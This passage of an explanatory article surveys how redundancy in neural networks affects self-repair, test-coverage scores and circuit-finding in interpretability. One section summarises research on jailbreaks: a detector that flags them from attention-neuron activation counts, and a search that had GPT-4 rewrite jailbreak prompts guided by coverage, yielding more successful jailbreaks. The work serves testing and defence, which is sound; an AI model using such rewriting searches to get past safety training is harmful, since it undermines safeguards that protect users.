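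Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to normalisation. Before a language model produces its answer, it divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left comes out larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15 points, and one head contributes 0.5 points. If removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, and the score falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. They estimate very roughly that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution.

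When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held normalisation fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their gain in importance, so normalisation doesn't explain most of that gain.

Self-repair also occurs outside specially chosen prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from models in several families while the models processed ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for some of the loss, but this repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested its method for finding backup heads on eight models other than GPT-2. In all eight, the heads it chose accounted for the effects of a removal better than randomly chosen heads did.

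Researchers don't yet know why training produces self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda propose that the running total is a draft answer, and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. A later head would then do a task only if no earlier head had done it. In support, they observe that GPT-2's backup heads supply names in other kinds of text even when the network is intact.

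If a backup head supplies names in other text, its active state is reachable. But the joint state in which the main heads are inactive on a sentence that would normally activate them may be unreachable. Rushing and Nanda warn that removing a part can put a model into a state that no input could produce. An intervention shows what the backup head would do in such a state, but not whether the state can occur without intervention.

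### Patterns ruled out by geometry, duplication or training data

On/off patterns can be missing for different reasons, as in this small example of four ReLU neurons that receive the same number *x*. Each column heading gives the total one neuron calculates, and the neuron is on when that total is positive.

| Input *x* | A: *x* − 1 | B: *x* − 2 | C: 3 − *x* | D: 2*x* − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Off | Off | On | Off |
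| 1.5 | On | Off | On | Off |
| 2.5 | On | On | On | On |
| 3.5 | On | On | Off | On |

As *x* increases, the pattern changes only at 1, 2 and 3, so only these four of the 16 patterns are reachable. Geometry rules out any pattern with A off and B on, because *x* can't be above 2 without also being above 1. Duplication rules out any pattern in which B and D differ, because D's total is always twice B's.

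A small change in the weights could remove some of these restrictions but not others. If further training moved D's threshold from 2 to 2.1, an input of 2.05 would turn on B but not D, and a fifth pattern would become reachable. No small change would allow B to be on while A is off.

Suppose that every training input is between 0 and 3. The pattern in the last row then never appears in training, so neuron C seems to be always on. Only the choice of data excludes this pattern, and an input of 3.5 would produce it. The silent neurons that Singh and Sajjad counted could also be silent only because of the choice of data, or they could be unable to fire on any input.

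Geometry alone can exclude nearly every pattern. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 ReLU neurons to memorise labels for random points on a plane. The 96 neurons have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible on/off patterns. Before training, the networks could reach only about 4,608 of them. This matches an estimate for networks with *N* neurons and *n* input numbers, when *N* is much larger than *n*:

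reachable patterns ≈ *N*ⁿ ÷ *n*!

With 96 neurons and two input numbers, the formula gives 96² ÷ 2 = 4,608 patterns. Copies can't explain the shortage, because the starting weights were random. In theory, a deep network can have exponentially more patterns than a shallow one, but in these experiments training never raised the number beyond a small multiple of its starting value, even though a larger number should have helped the networks memorise random labels.

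The restriction is this severe only because the input has two numbers. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, but counted patterns only along lines and planes through the space of possible images. A 96-neuron network produced roughly 96 patterns along a line. We can't infer from these counts how many patterns the full range of images could produce, because geometry need not exclude any pattern when a network has more input numbers than neurons.

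Counting a language model's possible inputs limits how many states it can reach. GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs. Its 36,864 neurons have about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ possible on/off patterns. Each input produces one pattern at its final token, so at most about one pattern in 10⁶²⁸³ is reachable there, whatever the model has learned. This limit applies only to patterns across the whole network, so it doesn't rule out any state of a particular pair of neurons.

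## Do coverage scores for neural networks tell us anything, and how does redundancy distort them?

Since neuron coverage appeared in 2017, researchers have proposed more than a dozen other coverage scores for neural networks. Some measure each neuron separately and others measure combinations of neurons, so a duplicated neuron affects them differently.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, A and B, whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training. Both feed a neuron D in the next layer, which adds their outputs and is on when the total is above 0. A tester runs four inputs:

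| Test | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | On |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | On |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | On |

If we add an exact copy of A or B to this layer and halve the weights that connect the original and its copy to D, the network gives the same answers as before on every input. Any change in a coverage score then comes from the duplication alone.

### Scores that look at one neuron at a time

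With a threshold of 0.5, the tests cover A but not B, so neuron coverage is 50%. Adding a copy of A raises it to 67%, while adding a copy of B instead lowers it to 33%.

*Multisection coverage* divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into equal sections and measures the fraction of sections that the tests reach. With four sections per neuron, A's outputs of 0 and 0.8 reach two sections, while B's outputs of 0 and 0.2 fall in the same one. The score is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Adding a copy of A raises it to 5 out of 12, while adding a copy of B instead lowers it to 4 out of 12.

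*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes two related scores that count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs below the minimum or above the maximum, and *strong activation coverage* counts only those above the maximum. A copied neuron leaves the range on exactly the same inputs as its original, so both scores again count one event twice. Even without copies, boundary coverage can include an impossible goal, because a ReLU neuron that output 0 in training can never go below that minimum.

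### Scores that look at several neurons

If we count on/off patterns across the layer, as Ma and colleagues did for small groups of neurons, the four tests cover all four patterns of A and B. Adding a copy of either neuron doubles the listed patterns to eight, but only four are reachable, so the score drops to 50% and no further test can raise it.

*Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. With *k* = 1, A and B both qualify. An exact copy always ties with its original, so if the tool breaks ties in favour of the neuron listed first, the copy never qualifies and the score can't exceed 67%.

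*Sign-sign coverage* adapts MC/DC to networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover the pair A and D if D switches on or off between them and A is the only neuron in its layer that switches. Tests 1 and 2 cover this pair, and tests 1 and 3 cover B and D. After we copy A, neither A nor its copy can switch alone, so tests can cover at most one of the three pairs, B and D. Repeated conditions in a program cause the same problem under the strict form of MC/DC.

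### A score based on covariance

Yuan and colleagues proposed a different kind of score, neural coverage or NLC, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). It has no threshold and no sections. Instead, it uses the *variance* of each neuron, which measures how widely its output spreads across the tests, and the *covariance* of each pair, which measures how far two outputs rise and fall together. For a layer with *m* neurons:

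NLC = Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)| ÷ *m*²

The sum includes every ordered pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A network's score is the total over its layers.

In the four tests, A has a variance of 0.16, B has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is 0. NLC is therefore 0.17 ÷ 4, or about 0.043. If we copy A, the value 0.16 appears four times in the sum: once for A, once for the copy and twice for their covariance. NLC rises to 0.65 ÷ 9, or about 0.072. Copying B instead lowers it to 0.20 ÷ 9, or about 0.022.

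The table collects the results. Its last column assumes that suitable inputs can take each neuron through its whole training range.

| Score | No copy | Copy of A | Copy of B | Highest possible with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Multisection, four sections | 37.5% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| On/off patterns | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
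| Top-k, *k* = 1 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Sign-sign | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| NLC | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.022 | No fixed limit |

Duplication can also leave a score unchanged. If we copy both A and B once, neuron coverage and multisection coverage don't change, because the number of covered items and the total number of items both double. NLC also stays the same, because the sum and *m*² both grow fourfold. But the tests now exercise only 4 of 16 on/off patterns, and sign-sign coverage is 0%, because no neuron in the layer can switch without its copy.

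### Problems with NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a coverage score, because it can fall when a tester adds tests and a coverage score never should. In their example, two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lower the variance to 62.5, although the tester has observed more of the neuron's behaviour.

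Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the tool keeps all four tests and the score is 62.5. If the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the tool discards the other two and the score is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of several image classifiers. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest for a collection of small pictures and up to 10.42% below it for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

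NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to judge how much testing remains. Although the formula covers every layer, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in all the networks tested. Duplicated neurons in earlier layers would therefore barely change the overall score.

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. For A and B, the determinant is 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016. They point out that it would distinguish patterns of correlation that NLC does not, though the score could still fall when tests are added. Redundancy causes another problem, which they don't discuss. If one neuron in a layer is an exact copy of another, the layer's outputs lie in a flat slice of the space, which has no volume, so the determinant is 0 whatever the tests are. A single neuron that never fires has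 the same effect, and over a fifth of the neurons in OPT-6.7B's first layer never fired in Singh and Sajjad's tests.

### Early studies of whether the scores find errors

Most studies of neural coverage get their errors from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that coverage scores divide up, while ordinary inputs are sparse in it. They suspected that earlier tools had found errors because the tools were searching for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

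A year later, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when a tool tries to raise neuron coverage. They took two algorithms that generate adversarial examples and added a reward for spreading activity more evenly across neurons. They used the modified algorithms to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight models. They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the model, for 64 combinations of model, algorithm and threshold. Only two correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

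As the researchers increased the weight of the coverage reward from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because an algorithm with two aims will usually do worse at the first when the second counts for more. The experiment is therefore good evidence against maximising neuron coverage when generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to compare existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise say they don't consider the score useless, and warn mainly against making it the objective.

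Chen and colleagues compared existing tests and first showed that the number of tests could explain earlier successes of coverage scores. For one image classifier, 5,000 ordinary pictures gave a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.50%, so the first increase doesn't show that the score responds to errors.

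The main study kept the number of tests fixed and varied the share of adversarial inputs across hundreds of test sets. It used nine pairs of models and datasets, covering pictures, driving and speech. If coverage reflects the ability to expose errors, sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs should score higher. Multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least moderate strength with this share in only 1 of 29 combinations of model and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the five scores that count neurons or sections, with 5 such positive correlations and 3 negative ones.

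They had more success with *surprise coverage*, which compares a network's activations on a test with its activations on the training data. A tool gives each test a number for how unusual its activations are, divides the range of these numbers into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. One version had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine pairs.

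However, this success depended on where the tester set the upper end of the range, and there is no established way to choose it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper end to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for a network that classifies handwritten digits fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08.

### Evidence from language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage scores on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then made small changes, such as misspelling a word, to create two more sets of 5,000. The model still classified every text in one set correctly but misclassified those in the other. Comparing these two sets shows whether coverage responds to the error or only to the altered text.

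The erroneous texts and the harmless changes raised most of the scores by nearly the same amount. The erroneous texts raised them by an average of 0.32 percentage points more according to the paper's summary, or 0.28 according to the calculation in its results. This difference was small but not always due to chance. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage in models that generate text word by word rose by 4.1 points for erroneous texts and 1.9 for harmless changes. At a threshold of 0.25, both sets raised it by only 0.2 points. Adding the erroneous texts lowered NLC for every model, which is the defect Kim and colleagues describe.

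The scores were better at measuring how varied a set of texts was. Ren's team compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets, one large and one smaller, made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller altered set lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. NLC and neuron coverage accounted for six of the seven failures in classification. Size alone can't explain these results, because the large altered set contained more texts than the original set but usually scored lower.

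In a related experiment, the team took 2,500 texts from one category and then added 2,500 more from either the same category or a different one. They expected the score to rise in both cases, and more for the new category. This happened in 30 of 33 configurations.

The test with altered texts follows a design that Yuan and colleagues had used for images. Kim and colleagues dispute its premise, arguing that altered copies of a few images may look repetitive to a person and still produce varied activity inside a network. When they built such a set from 100 randomly chosen images, its average activity differed very little from that of the full collection. When the 100 images all came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was about 190 times as large. The variety of an altered set therefore depends on which inputs the tester starts with. The experiment with categories avoids this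 objection because it uses unaltered texts.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. A tool randomly changed texts, then made further changes to those that raised coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts fooled the classifiers.

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
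| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three scores raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, which means the search found 29% more errors. The paper's abstract correctly gives the gain as 4.56 percentage points, but its introduction gives 3.35%. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors, which could easily be chance. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of guiding the search. The guided search could make further changes to texts it had already changed, while the unguided search made its changes to the original texts, so some of the extra errors may come from heavier editing.

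### A signal that detects jailbreaks

The strongest positive result comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 rewordings of those questions or 500 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Across four language models, the rewordings raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3.16%, and the jailbreaks raised it by 15.23%.

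They then built a jailbreak detector. For each prompt, they counted the active neurons in every attention layer as the model processed the last token, so a model with 12 layers gives 12 counts. They trained a small neural network on 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks to tell the two apart from these counts alone. Its average accuracy was 95.23% for OPT-125M, 93.92% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 91.69% for Pythia-12B, or 93.61% across the three models.

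These averages include prompts from sources that the detector had not seen in training. No rival method averaged above 77% on any of the three models. The detector was less reliable on some sources. For Pythia-12B, it missed 23% of one kind of jailbreak and wrongly flagged 18% of the questions from a test of truthfulness.

The counts clearly carry information about the prompt, but they may reflect its form more than its danger. The detector also worked on OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks stand out in such models partly because they use unusual templates and instructions.

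A detector also differs from a coverage score because it classifies one prompt at a time, while the score describes what a whole set of tests has exercised. Suppose two prompts each activate 30 of a layer's 100 neurons. Together they cover 30% of the layer if they activate the same neurons and 60% if they activate entirely different ones, but the detector receives the number 30 for each prompt in both cases.

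A large rise in coverage also doesn't show that a tester has looked everywhere. If every jailbreak activates the same 20 extra neurons, the first one tested adds all 20 to the score and later ones add nothing. Those neurons would be a reliable sign of a jailbreak, but the score wouldn't show how many other jailbreaks still worked.

Redundancy matters less to a detector for the same reason. If a neuron that responds to jailbreaks has five copies, the count rises by six instead of one, which may make the jailbreak easier to detect. The detector learns from examples what a high count means, so it doesn't need a list of possible states and works just as well if some states are impossible.

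Coverage can still help a tester look for jailbreaks. Zhou's team had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreak prompts over five rounds, and compared choosing the rewrite that raised coverage most in each round with choosing one at random. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful jailbreaks with coverage and 12 with random choice. This was a small trial on one model, but it agrees with Ren's finding that coverage can improve a search even when it is a poor measure of the tests.

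### How much redundancy explains

None of these studies varied a network's redundancy while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much redundancy contributed to the weak results. Two other causes have more direct support.

Some thresholds are too easy to pass. On the 5,000 original texts, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 was 96.6% for Llama-2, 99.1% for T5 and 100% for BERT, so erroneous texts could add almost nothing. A stricter threshold can leave nearly every neuron uncovered. In the eight image models that Harel-Canada's team studied, average neuron coverage on the unaltered images was 85.61% with a threshold of 0 and 1.20% with a threshold of 0.75. The choice of threshold can therefore change the score far more than the choice of tests.

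Errors also occur in regions that ordinary inputs have already covered. Chen and colleagues explain their results this way, and Li and colleagues' findings fit that explanation. In the layer with A and B, suppose the network goes wrong whenever A's output is above 0.9. Multisection coverage treats everything from 0.75 to 1 as one section. If the tests have already produced an output of 0.8, an input that takes A to 0.95 and triggers the error adds nothing to the score, with or without copies.

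Redundancy can explain less than the caps in the earlier table might suggest. Goals that no input can meet make a coverage score misleading as a measure of remaining work, but they don't by themselves make it worse at ranking test sets. Suppose a rule lists ten goals, and duplication adds ten more that no input can meet. A test set that met eight goals falls from 80% to 40%, and one that met six falls from 60% to 30%. The first set still scores higher, and the correlation between the scores and the number of errors found is unchanged.

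When some neurons are duplicated more than others, the ranking of tests by neuron coverage can change, because each copy is counted separately and tests that activate the copied neurons score higher. This could weaken the link between neuron coverage and errors, but only if the network has many close copies. Highly correlated pairs of neurons were rare in the layers of Llama-2-7B that Singh and Sajjad sampled, although looser kinds of redundancy may be more common.

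Sign-sign coverage is more vulnerable, because a copy makes goals impossible that tests could previously meet. Before we copied A, the score recorded whether A could switch D without help from B, but it can no longer record this. The large studies provide little evidence about this problem. Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their main comparison because it takes too long to calculate, and Ren and colleagues excluded both it and on/off combinations for similar reasons. The scores that exact copies distort most therefore have the least evidence about whether they find errors.

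## How does redundancy affect methods that map a network's circuits?

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network responsible for one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They call those parts and their connections a *circuit*. Coverage scores don't measure what each part does.

### How researchers find a circuit

The researcher chooses a task and a score for how well the network does it. They then remove or replace one part at a time, run the network again, and list the part if the score changes. There are three common ways to remove a part:

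- *zero ablation* sets its output to 0
- *mean ablation* sets its output to its average over some reference inputs
- *patching* gives it the value that it takes on a different input

When a neuron is tested by replacing its output, the result can depend on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their outputs to 0 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing the chosen neurons' outputs with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their outputs hardly vary between questions, so the model seems to rely on them as a constant, and there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

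*Interpretability in the Wild* replaced components' outputs with their averages because later parts of a network may depend on a component's usual output. It worked backwards through GPT-2 small, first finding the attention heads that directly affect the choice of name and then the heads that affect those. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

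The same paper proposes three criteria for a circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the average score of the whole network *M*, and *F*(*C*) the score with everything outside circuit *C* removed. *M* ∖ *K* is the network without the parts in *K*.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit does the task about as well as the network, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the two stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*M* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is small.
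- *Minimality*: every part matters in some situation. For each part *v*, there is a set *K* of other parts in the circuit such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes the score a lot.

GPT-2 small scores 3.56 on the name task, and the circuit comes within 0.46 of that. A smaller circuit that leaves out both the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name comes within 0.1. The smaller circuit is at least as faithful but less complete, because the full network keeps working when the main heads are removed and the smaller circuit doesn't. Even the larger circuit is incomplete. A search for the subsets of heads whose removal most widens the gap between circuit and network found one that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score.

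### Removing one of two copies

*Interpretability in the Wild* explains the need for completeness with a hypothetical network that contains two identical circuits, A and B. Each circuit calculates *f*, and the network outputs "A or B".

| Intervention | Output when *f* is 1 | Output when *f* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
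| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network has two copies of a computation and needs at least one of them to do a task. A researcher who sets one copy at a time to 0 sees no change and leaves both off the map. If the researcher instead keeps each seemingly unnecessary part removed while testing the next, the map includes only the copy tested second.

The last row shows that the researcher could have noticed A by setting it to 1, just as a chip tester can detect a gate stuck at 1. Patching will sometimes set A to 1, because A may be 1 on the input that supplies the replacement value.

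A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful but not complete, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the network still has B. A circuit containing both is complete. It is also minimal, because each matters once the other is removed. However, fully checking completeness requires testing every subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

A one-at-a-time search can also make the opposite mistake of keeping copies the network doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three neurons whose input *x* is between 0 and 1. The first two are identical ReLU neurons, the third passes *x* on unchanged, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. The two copies cancel, so the output is *x*. Removing only the first or only the third neuron makes the output 0, and removing only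 the second makes it 2*x*. Every neuron therefore looks essential, but removing the first two together leaves the output unchanged.

### What share of the circuits has someone explained?

Suppose a calculation has three steps, the network has two interchangeable copies of each step, and either copy can pass its result to either copy of the next. A researcher can build a faithful circuit by choosing one copy of each step, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 circuits. Fully describing one of them explains 1 of 8 circuits (12.5%), 3 of 6 parts (50%) or 3 of 3 steps (100%). Such percentages, including a tester's figure for the share of a network's circuits exercised, mean little unless the researcher or tester says whether copies count once or separately.

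Nobody has a complete list of the circuits in a real network, so we can't calculate what fraction of them a method has found. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested its possible subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

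As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the larger figure is an underestimate because the team had to limit the search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

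These circuits are not all separate copies of a calculation. The search accepted any subnetwork that gave the right answers, even if it included unnecessary parts, so some circuits may differ only in parts that do nothing. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of them, but Méloux and colleagues report that doing so still left more than one explanation.

Yavuz found a related ambiguity in language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In most cases the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one.

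Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference on their own. This happened in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 of the questions that the full group had changed in three models. The subsets need not be copies of each other, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and any subset with a large enough total effect could change the preference. This fits Yavuz's observation that separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference was weak, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results.

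Researchers can also get different circuits from the same network by changing the settings of their tools. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would write compatible descriptions of how a network reaches decisions, which European law requires companies to document for high-risk AI systems. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a description. The most common description (41%) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28%) to a small circuit in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different descriptions 73% of the time.

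The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, partly because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 1,000 shares only 1% of the combined total. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they indicated, the descriptions still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Redundancy doesn't seem to be the main cause, because interchangeable copies should behave alike, and the behaviour of these circuits was almost uncorrelated. The study covers one model and one task.

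### Tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random example, the circuit and the full network are equally likely to get the higher score.
- *Independence*: once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to those of the full network.
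- *Minimality*: removing any connection does more damage than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had built into networks passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had found in trained networks, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing program documentation passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which helps GPT-2 small complete a range of years with a later year, failed all three. They still matched the full network more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections.

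A circuit that lists only one of two copies would fail the independence test, because the other copy still does the task. A circuit that lists both would pass that test but fail the minimality test, because removing a connection from either copy changes nothing. *Interpretability in the Wild* would count the same pair as minimal, because its definition allows one copy to be removed before the other is tested. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Some of the removable connections in the name circuit may belong to backup heads, which are in the circuit on purpose.

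An average can also hide the inputs on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied values for the parts outside the circuit, which gave a million combinations per task. For each combination, they measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full network's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

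| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Program documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the worst inputs for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive for most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. If they are right, a researcher who checked only average performance could easily miss those parts. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top prediction matched the network's even on its ten worst inputs. This test was harder than the circuits' original tests because the paired sentences could differ in every detail, not just in the names or years.

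Sampling can miss rare behaviour even when the researcher looks for bad cases. With 1,049 independent samples, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso can state a bound that has a 95% chance of covering at least 99% of inputs. The bound may not hold for the remaining 1%, which could include the only inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour.

### Interventions that create unreachable states

When a researcher sets A to 0 while its copy B is 1, the pair enters a state that no input can produce. Replacing A's value with one from another input also creates an unreachable state whenever *f* differs between the two inputs. To change A and stay within the reachable states, the researcher must change B as well, but then can't tell which copy caused the effect.

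The problem also arises without copies. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping single values will eventually leave the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the axes. In a box, every combination of values can occur, which is the condition that Nair calls "unrelated". An exact copy always violates this condition. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used kinds of intervention pushed the activations of real networks outside their usual range.

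Unreachable states can mislead a researcher about how a network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, neurons 1 and 3 both copy the input and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 has no effect on it.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
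|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with neuron 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of neurons 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher patches a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons. The patch raises the sum of neurons 1 and 2 from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. This turns on neuron 2, which no input can do, and the output becomes 5, as it does when the researcher patches neuron 3. The researcher could wrongly conclude that neurons 1 and 2 carry the input to the output.

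One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output. Here that leaves neuron 2, which is 0 on both inputs, so patching it alone changes nothing, showing that the original patch's effect was an illusion. Measuring the size of the change wouldn't reveal this, because the misleading patch moves the network's state only half as far as the real difference between the two inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about larger networks. It also cites a result from Makelov's team: patching one direction in a layer of GPT-2 small cut the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly raised it.

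Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's team that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. As Méloux and colleagues summarise the reply, an explanation remains useful if it lets people predict and control what the network does, even when the intervention uses a normally dormant path. They think the dispute goes away once researchers say what their explanation is for.

The two-copy network supports this. Setting A to 0 is unnatural, but it shows that B can do the task alone, and setting both to 0 shows that the network has no third copy. No ordinary input could reveal either fact. It would be wrong to conclude that A does nothing in normal operation, because A calculates *f* on every input. Similarly, the last row of the table correctly shows what neuron 2 would do if something turned it on, which an inspector looking for hidden behaviour would want to know.

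Grant and colleagues likewise argue that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the network's output, but one that activates an idle part may, and it can appear harmless in one context yet alter the answer in another. They reduced the problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters by searching for interventions that had the intended effect and kept activations close to natural ones. Accuracy didn't suffer, but they warn that smaller departures from natural activations don't guarantee that every hidden path stays inactive.

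### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use proofs instead of sampling. Their proofs cover every input within a small distance of a few images, which is an infinite set. Their first guarantee is that when the parts outside the circuit are fixed at 0, the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output on all those inputs. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

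The search starts with the whole network and drops each part if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds without it. Hadad's team compared this method with an otherwise identical search that checks only the sample images. The table gives averages per circuit, and its fourth column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling met the guarantee.

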